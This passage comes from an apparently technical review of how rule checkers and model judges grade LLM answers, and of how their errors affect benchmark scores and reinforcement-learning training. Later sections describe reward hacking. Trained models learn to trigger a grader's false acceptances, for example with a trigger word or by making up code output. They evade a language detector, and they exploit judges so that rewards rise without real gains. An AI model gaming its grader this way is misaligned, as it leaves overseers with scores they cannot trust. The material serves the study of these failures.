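Supporters of rules and judges can reply that these methods only move the equivalence decision from training to evaluation. Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree with multiple-choice questions and Math-Verify, so its MMLU-Pro scores come from a benchmark whose options leak information. Yu and colleagues found that rule-based scripts made mistakes on questions that weren't multiple choice, and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 as graders instead. Huang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade every benchmark except a writing test, which had its own grading model.

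Moving the equivalence decision from training to evaluation still helps, because evaluation needs far fewer verdicts, so researchers can use a slower grader or check some verdicts by hand. The model also doesn't learn from those verdicts, so a weakness in the grader can distort a score without teaching the model to exploit it. But Gupta and Joshi report that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. A lead of a point or two over another paper's result may therefore come from the grader rather than the training method.

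## Which mistakes each method makes, how often, and by what standard

Graders often differ on purpose, because a benchmark's designers have to decide how much rounding, missing detail or extra detail to allow. The error rate is how often a grader's verdicts depart from those decisions, so the same verdict can be a mistake under one standard and correct under another.

### How close a number has to be

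*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tests models on everyday calculations and uses the results of Omni's online calculators as references. One question is what a deposit of $50,000 will be worth after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The reference is $53,892.27, and an answer must match every digit that the calculator displays. Two of the five models gave that figure. The other three answered with $53,890.45, $53,906.50 and $53,908.65, and got no credit.

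All three rejected replies are within 0.04% of the reference. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) accepts any value within 5%, so all five models would have passed under its rule. The judge prompts in *Physics-R1* (2026), which grades olympiad problems, allow 1% or 2% for rounding. A bank customer would want the exact balance, but 5% may be fair for an environmental estimate. The environmental paper reports regrading the answers offline and describes 5% as within a range where the choice of tolerance makes little difference.

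Model judges get similarly varied instructions. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenAI's benchmark of olympiad and research problems in science. Its grading prompt, which Iwase and colleagues reprint, accepts 6.69 when the reference is 6.7. For mathematics competitions, Iwase and colleagues used a prompt modelled on that of MathArena, another benchmark, which accepts two numbers only if they are identical. According to *Evo-Bench* (2026), the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, requires strict equivalence but allows a small numerical tolerance. The judge's instructions in *StudyBench* (2026) allow "reasonable rounding" and leave the model to decide what is reasonable.

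As with SimpleQA's dates, the best solution is probably to state the required precision in the question. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, does this in 17 of its question templates, for example by asking for an order quantity in whole units. It then rejects an answer with the wrong digits even if the value is within its usual tolerance.

Graders also need rules for units and signs. ORCA accepts kilojoules for kilowatt-hours if the conversion is right. The environmental benchmark converts units only when both the reply and the reference include them, and it stores both values as references when the sign depends on convention. EngTrace compares absolute values, so −5 matches 5. This avoids marking an answer wrong for using a different sign convention, but it also accepts real sign errors.

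Small grading errors add up on questions with several parts. Physics-R1 counts a problem as correct only if every part is correct. Under that rule, a grader that falsely rejects 5% of correct parts, independently, will falsely reject about 19% of fully correct four-part answers.

### Rules from quiz contests

Organizers of quiz contests have long had to settle disputes about detail, because contestants complain about unfair rulings. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted the rules of the television show *Jeopardy!* and of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American contest organizer, for grading machines. They dropped some rules, such as those on pronunciation, and ended up with seven. Here are some of their rulings:

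| Question | Reference | Reply | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year did World War II end? | Sep 2, 1945 | 1945 | Correct |
| How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | Wrong, because it must be a range |
| Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | Correct |
| When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | Correct |
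| In what insect family is protective coloring common? | beetle | beetle and formicidae | Wrong, because of the addition |
| When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA Championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Correct, though not on the list |

Bulian and colleagues would also accept "August 3, 2009", but Ellinger and Groh would not. Under the quiz rules, the required detail depends on the question and the reference. For the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with the reference "France", the answer "Europe" is too vague, but it would be acceptable if the question's author had wanted a continent.

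A model can break rules even when they are written down. Li, Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4 write practice examples for each rule, with verdicts. It disagreed with people most often about numbers, and often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. After GPT-4 checked its own verdicts, the researchers reviewed 300 more of the examples, mostly about numbers, and corrected or removed 245. They focused on the kind of example GPT-4 judged worst, so this isn't its overall error rate.

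### Ambiguous questions and incomplete references

As in the Warriors question, a grader can apply its reference answer correctly and still give the wrong grade. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model's answers that had been marked wrong. It found that 16.4% were correct and had been rejected because the reference answer was incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

An ambiguous question has the same effect. In an example from Saparina and Lapata, someone asks about Bohemia's rule over Silesia, then asks "What other state ruled it?" This could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it or the ruler in the 14th century, so there are three correct answers. If the dataset stores only one, a grader will reject the other two.

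One remedy is to store an answer for every reading of the question. In *DAFE*, a study of model judges (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), human annotators accepted an answer if it fully matched any of the references. For FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having each olympiad question supply all the variables and units needed for its answer. They discarded any question on which the writer and reviewer couldn't agree. Requiring answers that are easy to check narrows the test. The olympiad set includes less biology because fewer biology questions have such answers.

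### An audit of four rule checkers

Esther Xin's September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids these disputes by using only rewrites that are certain to preserve an answer's meaning or certain to change it. Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets. The synthetic answers covered forms that are rare in those datasets, such as sets and intervals.

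A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 categories. One adds a full stop to `\frac{1}{2}`, and another changes it to `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which only affects how large the fraction looks. Each checker compared the rewritten answer with the original. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts.

The four checkers were two configurations of Math-Verify, a string normalizer from DeepSeekMath, and a reference cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests. The table shows how they did on rewrites they should have accepted.

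| Checker | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath string normalizer | 95.2% | 100% |
| Reference cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The cascade accepted every rewrite it could process, but it couldn't process some, including every unreduced fraction. The other three methods always returned a verdict but rejected some correct answers. A developer would fix processing failures in the parser and wrong rejections in the comparison rule, so Xin recommends reporting the two separately.

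Xin scored each checker only on the categories it is supposed to handle, so the scores aren't fully comparable. The string normalizer's score excludes all sets and unreduced fractions, which it always rejects. The paper's figures imply that, across all 31,266 rewrites, the string normalizer accepted about 87%, as did the cascade, and the plain version of Math-Verify accepted about 42%. The string normalizer also no longer leads when the synthetic answers are left out.

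The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, again counting all categories. This is probably the audit's most useful result for anyone reading a benchmark score, because if a paper names only Math-Verify, readers can't tell which configuration it used. Differences were even larger for two kinds of answers, with acceptance ranging from 0% to 75.1% for boxed answers and from 0% to 100% for scientific notation. Xin doesn't count these differences as faults, because the checkers were designed for different inputs.

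Hugging Face had earlier reported that one checker accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed LaTeX parsing for the rest. Xin found a simpler cause in whitespace and punctuation, which accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, partly because half of all the rewrites were of this kind. The same checker rejected rewritten sets at about the same rate (37.5%, against 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation), but sets came up less often.

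### Why 10,001 passed for 10,000

The audit also found a false acceptance that depends on the size of the number. The cascade's numerical test allows a relative error of one in ten thousand:

$$\frac{|a - b|}{|b|} \le 10^{-4}$$

The cascade accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. A reply of 10,001 to a reference of 10,000 has a relative error of exactly 1/10,000 and passes, while a reply of 5,001 to a reference of 5,000 has twice that error and fails. The average acceptance rate over the test, 16.0%, does not show this split.

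For a reference of one million, this rule accepts every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. A smaller tolerance only raises the reference value at which off-by-one answers start to pass. With NVIDIA's example tolerance of one in a million, that value is about a million. A better fix is to require an exact match when the question asks for an exact whole number.

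### What the audit can't show

Xin used no outputs from language models, so the 53.8% doesn't mean that Math-Verify's plain configuration rejects almost half of correct answers in practice. If models rarely end the extracted answer with a full stop, that fault will rarely matter. Xin calls the measurements a lower bound on false rejections of real outputs, but this doesn't follow, because real answers may contain fewer of the forms that fail. They may also contain untested forms. The audit included no training runs, so it didn't measure how these errors affect a model that learns from them.

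### Model judges by subject

Testing a model judge on real responses requires human labels. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 questions at the level of university courses and academic competitions, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them. (Liu and colleagues tested CompassVerifier on a different benchmark with the same name.) Experts then marked the answers, accepting "NaCl" for "sodium chloride" and everyday or Latin names in biology. They marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but stated a different final answer.

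The table compares xVerify-8B, which was trained for grading, with Qwen3-14B, a general model. Both saw the full response and had room to write out their reasoning.

| Subject | xVerify-8B: accuracy | xVerify-8B: false rejections | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 44.2% | 85.4% | 19.9% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 3.5% | 92.6% | 4.1% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 8.9% | 84.3% | 7.1% |
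| Physics | 92.6% | 7.3% | 97.0% | 1.5% |

Both judges rejected the most correct answers in mathematics, by a wide margin. The paper doesn't give false-acceptance rates, but readers can calculate them, because the percentages fit whole numbers of answers only if 362 of the 999 mathematics responses were correct. On that basis, xVerify-8B rejected 160 correct answers and accepted 24 wrong ones, while Qwen3-14B rejected 72 and accepted 74.

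Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller general model, was 86.7% accurate on physics. That is slightly worse than accepting every answer, since about 88% of them were correct.

A judge's performance also depends on what it reads and how much it may write. xVerify-9B's accuracy rose from 89.1% to 91.0% when it saw the whole response instead of only the boxed answer. When Li, Li and colleagues limited the output to eight tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no usable verdicts, presumably because they reason before they answer. Larger models didn't always score higher. Qwen3-32B scored 84.7% overall, compared with 91.1% for Qwen3-14B.

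These comparisons have some weaknesses. Every judge received xVerify's prompt, which may have favoured the xVerify models, and one model wrote all the responses. The biology percentages appear to come from only 249 answers, although the paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject. The false-rejection figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so small differences deserve little weight.

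### How often people disagree

Human labels aren't perfect either. Agreement scores between VerifyBench's annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. Badshah and Sajjad had three graduate students grade 7,500 answers from five models on five question sets. They told the students to accept different wordings and harmless extra context, and to reject answers that left out something essential. The students agreed on at least 96% of the answers for most combinations of model and question set, but on only 90% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to trivia questions.

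Disagreement among human graders limits how precisely anyone can measure a good grader's accuracy. If a judge differs from the human majority on 3% of answers, those differences may be mistakes, or they may match the view of a reasonable minority.

Li, Mondal and colleagues gathered 371 difficult *Jeopardy!* responses with the experts' final rulings. One clue asked for a fiber-optic instrument that a surgeon could use to look inside you, and the reference answer was "laparoscope". The show first rejected "endoscope" but later accepted it. None of the six automatic methods the researchers tried matched the final rulings more than 40% of the time, while accepting every response would have matched them 68% of the time. These cases were unusually hard, but they are also the ones where a simple word comparison is least useful.

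### Do rules reject and judges accept?

A common generalization is that rules mostly reject correct answers while model judges mostly accept wrong ones. Badshah and Sajjad's results strongly support the claim about rules. Their containment-match rule accepted only 11 wrong answers. In one, the model gave 1944 as the start of a war and the reference gave 1944 as the end of it.

False rejections were far more common, making up 17.0% to 34.7% of all responses on four of the question sets. They were an even larger share of the correct answers. For example, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the annotators accepted 56.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, but only 34.3% of all its answers contained the reference, so the rule rejected at least 39% of the correct ones.

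Audits sometimes report the share of rejections that were mistaken, which is easy to confuse with the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. If a checker accepts 900 correct answers and rejects 100 responses, 38 of them correct, then 38% of its rejections are mistaken, but its false-rejection rate is only about 4% (38 of 938).

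Some evidence also suggests that model-based graders accept more wrong answers than rule-based ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a model judge's false-acceptance rate was 33.6% and a rule checker's was zero. When Li, Mondal and colleagues tested BEM, a classifier trained on SQuAD answers, on a different kind of question, it disagreed with people on 702 of 1,688 answers, while token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 disagreed on only 51. BEM accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less".

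But there are clear exceptions in both directions. Xin's cascade is a rule-based checker that accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another, used to test whether models can work out a general rule from examples. It checked only the predicted labels, so models could pass by listing labels without finding the general rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Model judges can also be too strict. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, which used artificial wrong answers, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Badshah and Sajjad found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral often rejected correct answers whose wording or level of detail differed from the reference. Mistral 7B rejected "Hermann Müller" as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, on the grounds that Müller had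 been chancellor, although the reference answer was identical.

Their judges made the opposite mistake on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Asked when the Patriots last played the Dolphins, a model replied January 1, 2023. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but the judge accepted the reply and wrote that the dates matched.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. This fits the evidence better than the generalization that rules err in one direction and models in the other. That generalization is still a fair guide for rules that match text, but it is much weaker for model judges, so a developer has to measure how often they err in each direction.

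Combining judges helps with some of these errors. Badshah and Sajjad used two judges and called in a third when they disagreed, which happened for 1,318 of the 7,500 answers. The combined verdicts usually agreed with people more often than any single judge's did. But a third judge can't correct a mistake that the first two share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that combining them was only about as useful as combining two independent judges.

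### Correcting a reported score

If both error rates are known, one can estimate a model's true accuracy from its reported accuracy. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate. The grader accepts most of the correct answers and a few of the wrong ones, so the observed score is

$$o = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a = a + pJ$$

where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*, as before. Solving for *p* gives

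$$p = \frac{o - a}{J}$$

If the observed score is 60%, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or 64.7%. At that rate, 647 of 1,000 answers are correct. The grader accepts about 582 of those and 18 of the 353 wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the observed 60%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

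The estimate is accurate only if the two rates are. If the false-rejection rate were really 20%, the true accuracy would be 73.3%. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the observed score or the false-acceptance rate, so the correction becomes unreliable when a grader barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The rates also have to come from the same kind of questions and answers as the score being corrected, so Xin's figures for artificial rewrites would be no use for correcting a benchmark score.

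### How two models can swap places

A grader's false-rejection rate can differ between models, because some write answers that look less like the reference. Suppose two models face the same grader:

| | True accuracy | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, wordy | 70% | 20% | 2% | 56.6% |
| Model B, terse | 66% | 5% | 2% | 63.4% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B's measured score is almost seven points higher. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates recovers the true accuracies, 70% for A and 66% for B. Using the average false-rejection rate of 12.5% for both models gives 63.9% for A and 71.8% for B, which widens B's false lead. As long as *J* is positive, a correction that uses the same rates for every model cannot change their order.

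When Li, Mondal and colleagues graded answers to questions about stories, the ranking of two models also depended on the grading method. Exact match gave Flan-T5, an older model that gives short answers, 44.8% and GPT-3.5 17.0%. CFMatch, their small trained classifier, gave Flan-T5 92.6% and GPT-3.5 97.0%. They find CFMatch's ranking more plausible because GPT-3.5 is newer and probably larger, but that doesn't show whether CFMatch graded the answers correctly.

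Badshah and Sajjad's data allow a better test, because people marked the same answers. These are the scores that four graders gave two models on 300 FreshQA questions:

| Grader | Mixtral | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| Reference appears in the answer | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B as judge | 67.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 87.0% | 75.3% |

According to the human majority, Mixtral was ahead by five answers out of 300, which is too few to say which model is better. Each automatic grader's scores showed a gap of more than ten points, but which model was ahead depended on the grader.

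## How much wrong verdicts harm reinforcement learning

Much of the disagreement about faulty graders arises because studies test different kinds of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that a model learned to write code almost as well when the training program reversed a fifth of its rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that wrong reference answers significantly damage a model's reasoning. Random grading mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of responses, but a model can learn to give the kind of wrong answer that a grader repeatedly accepts.

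### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at a rate *a* and rejects correct ones at a rate *r*, whatever the answers look like. Let *c* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response earns an average reward of *a*, and a correct one earns 1 − *r*. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid c] = a + (1 - a - r)\,c = a + Jc$$

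If a share *p* of the group is correct, the group's average reward is *a* + *Jp*. Subtracting this from the reward leaves

$$(a + Jc) - (a + Jp) = J(c - p)$$

With a perfect grader, the average learning signal would be *c* − *p*, so random errors multiply it by *J*. The false-acceptance rate *a* does not appear as a separate term because it raises every response's expected reward equally.

Cai, Wang and colleagues ran the MATH-500 test mentioned earlier, in which a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and a model judge accepted 33.6% of them. Gupta and Joshi also report that the rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and the judge rejected 16.2%. *J* is therefore 0.896 for the rule checker and 0.502 for the judge. If both graders erred at random, the judge would give little more than half the learning signal of the rule checker. With a *J* of zero, the model being trained would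 learn nothing on average, and with a negative *J* it would learn to give wrong answers.

GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that noise changes this spread too. For a large group, the signal is then multiplied by

$$J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \quad \text{where } q = a + Jp$$

Putting in the MATH-500 rates gives these factors:

| Share of the group that is correct | Rule checker | Model judge |
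|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The rule checker errs most often on easy questions, because the model gives many correct answers that it can wrongly reject. The judge wrongly accepts more answers on hard questions, where more of the answers are wrong, and these are usually the questions a developer most wants the model to learn from.

Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, asked when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. They treat training as a competition between ways of reasoning, in which the more successful ones spread, much as in natural selection. In the simplest model of this kind, the share of correct responses changes over time at the rate

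$$\frac{dp}{dt} = J\,p(1-p)$$

If *J* is positive, *p* approaches 1. The judge from the MATH-500 test would take about 1.8 times as long as the rule checker to reach the same *p* (0.896/0.502). Its errors would therefore slow learning without changing the model's final accuracy.

Real training runs stop long before they reach the eventual outcome. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code. The model scored 20.8 when the verdicts had no errors. When *J* was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. The greater harm from false acceptances fits the table above, since the model failed most of the problems.

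*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power closes the gap in accuracy. The experiments added errors to the rewards of two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and varied the number of responses per question. The gap remained even with many more responses. However, generating more responses per question is different from training for longer, which should help according to the theory.

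Longer training may not help either if the program penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength *β*, the best the model can do is multiply its initial odds of a correct answer by *e*^(*J*/*β*). If it starts at 20% accuracy and *β* is 0.5, it ends at 65% with a perfect grader, 60% with the rule checker and 41% with the judge, however long the training lasts.

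### Experiments with random flips

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without any reversals. That is remarkably little damage, given that reversing 40% of rewards leaves a *J* of only 0.2. At 50%, where *J* is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though *J* was 0.4, twice its value in the 40% Qwen run. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how much noise a particular model can take.

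For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye used 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed test results in four ways, each with a probability of 10%, and scored the trained models with the real tests. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| What the training program reversed | Best validation score |
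|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All test results for all responses to a problem | 0.891 |
| One test's result for all responses to a problem | 0.893 |
| All test results for one response | 0.864 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 |

The error rate is the same in the last four rows, but errors that hit the whole group did less harm. Reversing every reward in a group also reverses every advantage, so +0.82 becomes −0.82. With a reversal probability of *s*, the average advantage is

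$$(1-s)A + s(-A) = (1-2s)A$$

If the program reverses all the rewards in 10% of groups, nine groups in ten are unaffected and the tenth trains the model in the wrong direction. If it reverses the rewards of single responses at the same rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong reward, and the rewards rank responses incorrectly in many more groups.

The main evidence for the title's claim comes from reversals of whole groups. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training. It stayed within about 2 points at 30%, but performance dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than normal training to 1.8 points better, so the paper rightly gives no safe error rate.

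The program also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one round usually had correct ones in the next. But an equivalence checker that can't match "the early Polish state" with "Poland" will make that mistake every time, so the experiment is better evidence about random errors than about rule-based checkers with gaps in their alias lists.

Other setups tolerate random errors less well. Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping verdicts in the experiments for *Noise-corrected GRPO* lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Training ran for a fixed length and penalized moving away from the starting model, but it did not use clipping, which is the usual limit on how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the training setup caused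 part of the loss.

### Wrong references that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which is worse than random noise. Suppose a model often gives Einstein's birth year as "1878" instead of "1879", and the stored reference is also "1878". The grader rejects every correct answer and accepts the model's common mistake. If 60% of the model's wrong answers are "1878", *J* for this question is 1 − 0.6 − 1, or −0.6, so training makes the model worse at it.

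A reference of "1431" would be just as wrong, but the model would almost never give that answer, so all its responses would get a reward of zero and it would learn nothing from the question. The harm therefore depends on which wrong answers the dataset contains, as well as how many.

Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang's wrong references lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. The trained models also did worse than the untrained model when given several attempts at each problem.

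Zhu and Kang argue that the data was contaminated in earlier studies that concluded data quality hardly matters. Those studies had results similar to the 9.8-point loss here, which may seem small for training in which every reference is wrong. In Zhu and Kang's study, as mentioned earlier, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were correct. A grader that rejects correct answers can therefore make a dataset look noisier than it is, and make training look more robust to noise.

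### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Training can also make a rare false acceptance common. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are correct and accepted, 5% are wrong in a way that the grader always accepts, and 75% are wrong and rejected. The grader accepts only 5 of every 80 wrong responses, so *J* is 0.94.

Training makes every accepted response more likely. If it multiplies the probabilities of correct responses and accepted wrong ones by the same factor, their ratio stays at four to one while rejected responses disappear. The model ends up answering correctly 80% of the time but receiving full reward every time. By then *J* is zero, because the grader accepts every wrong response the model still gives. If the grader's errors had been random, with the same starting *J*, the model would have kept improving.

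In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong verdicts affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and introduced one fault at a time into the grader. With a correct grader, both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, improved from about 20% to 90%.

| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
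|---|---|
| Gives some wrong verdicts at random | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Slower learning, until the model stops using the marker |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | A plateau below normal training |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | A plateau |
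| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Collapse to almost zero |

The false rejections did surprisingly little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text. But if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't avoid the rejections and gets no useful signal from that subject.

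The tolerance for close answers resembles the numerical rules that many checkers use, but it was much wider, at 10% or 100% of the correct value. By about step 50, the grader accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all responses then received the same reward, so training could do little to make the model's answers more exact.

Egashira and colleagues then halved this range, so that the grader accepted wrong answers only above the correct value, or only below it. The grader made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes a model towards systematically overestimating or underestimating.

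Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the keyword was the polite opening word and 0.6% when it was the programming language, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. A model can still do the calculation correctly after a polite opening, but naming the programming language led the model to write code and make up the output, because it couldn't run the code.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a conditional advantage. They took the responses that contain a trigger *t*, called that set *S*ₜ, and averaged the advantages *A*\* that a perfect grader would give them:

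$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

For example, a group of four responses might have two correct ones, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, each with an advantage of −1. If a phrase occurs in one correct response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced bad reasoning. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out before doing harm, because responses containing them seldom earned rewards for being correct.

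With a perfect grader at every tenth step, models that would have plateaued mostly improved later instead. Preventing collapse took a perfect grader at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger along with correct reasoning.

These experiments are strong evidence that a grader's initial error rate poorly predicts the result of training. They are less informative about how often this happens, because Egashira and colleagues chose the faults themselves. A real grader may have several faults at once, and a model may never find some of them.

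### Rules and judges as rewards

*From Accuracy to Robustness* examined graders that people use in practice. On one mathematics dataset, model judges raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of the same paper, notes that false rejections by rule checkers do more harm as the model being trained gets stronger. One possible reason is that a stronger model gives more correct answers, and in the table of GRPO factors, the rule checker's factor drops from 0.94 to 0.68 as the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 90%.

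The judges caused the problem described earlier, in which rewards rise without a matching gain in correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a judge fine-tuned for grading, the problem began only at about step 450, so a short training run would have ended before it appeared. The model learned to exploit this judge, which wrote out its verdicts as text, but not a judge that only classified answers. Some judges accept responses with no content, and training can converge on such responses.

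Small judges seem especially risky. In another experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a model judge predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so the false-rejection rate didn't reveal the problem. But the paper reports only one run per judge and doesn't identify what went wrong.

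A grader that is much more accurate on a fixed set of answers can improve training only slightly when used as the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify as a grader, but replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### A second look at rejected answers

Rule checkers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a developer can keep their acceptances and have a model review only their rejections. *TinyV* (2025), the source of the audit in which 38.5% of rejected responses were correct, describes a small verifier that does this.

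Gupta and Joshi report that adding TinyV's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The hybrid grader in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which also runs the rule first, raised scores by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

A second check on rejected answers can't remove false rejections without risking new false acceptances. Suppose the rule checker and judge from the MATH-500 test make independent errors. The rule checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers, and the judge accepts 83.8% of those, which cuts false rejections to 1.7%. But the judge also checks every wrong answer and accepts 33.6% of them. The combined *J* is 0.647, compared with 0.896 for the rule checker alone.

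The judge would raise *J* only if its false-acceptance rate were below 0.104 × 0.838, or 8.7%. TinyV's gains suggest that its verifier was accurate enough, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper does not report the verifier's false-acceptance rate. A developer copying the method would need that number.

### When the answers are hard to compare

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* provides the clearest comparison of graders. It reports results from training Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with three graders each. DeepScaleR contains many numerical answers from competitions. The Principia Collection, which the paper introduces, contains only complex answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. The table shows average scores across benchmarks with complex, numerical and multiple-choice answers. The model scored 13.3 before training.

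| Grader used for the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Trained judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On Principia, the choice of grader decided whether the model more than doubled its score or fell below its starting point.

Training with Math-Verify gave a better model than training with the small judge, even though the small judge agreed with people on 82.7% of 168 difficult comparisons and Math-Verify on only 6.0%. Part of the explanation is that the comparisons were chosen because Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI model, disagreed on them, so Math-Verify's score there is weak evidence of how it does on ordinary answers.

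The paper's conclusion that even a slightly imperfect grader can do a lot of damage seems too broad, because Math-Verify also made many mistakes and training with it still helped a little. On the same 168 cases, the small judge accepted 93% of the equivalent answers, but about 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Errors that the model could exploit would explain the judge's result better than its overall error rate does, although the paper doesn't show that the model exploited any.

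The large judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also had an advantage because it had written the Principia problems and produced their reference answers by majority vote, using its own verdicts to decide which answers counted as the same. The data therefore already reflected its standard of equivalence. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the trained model's score also rose from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, where answers are whole numbers. With the small judge, that score fell to 0.4%.

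### Adding a graded score to the rule

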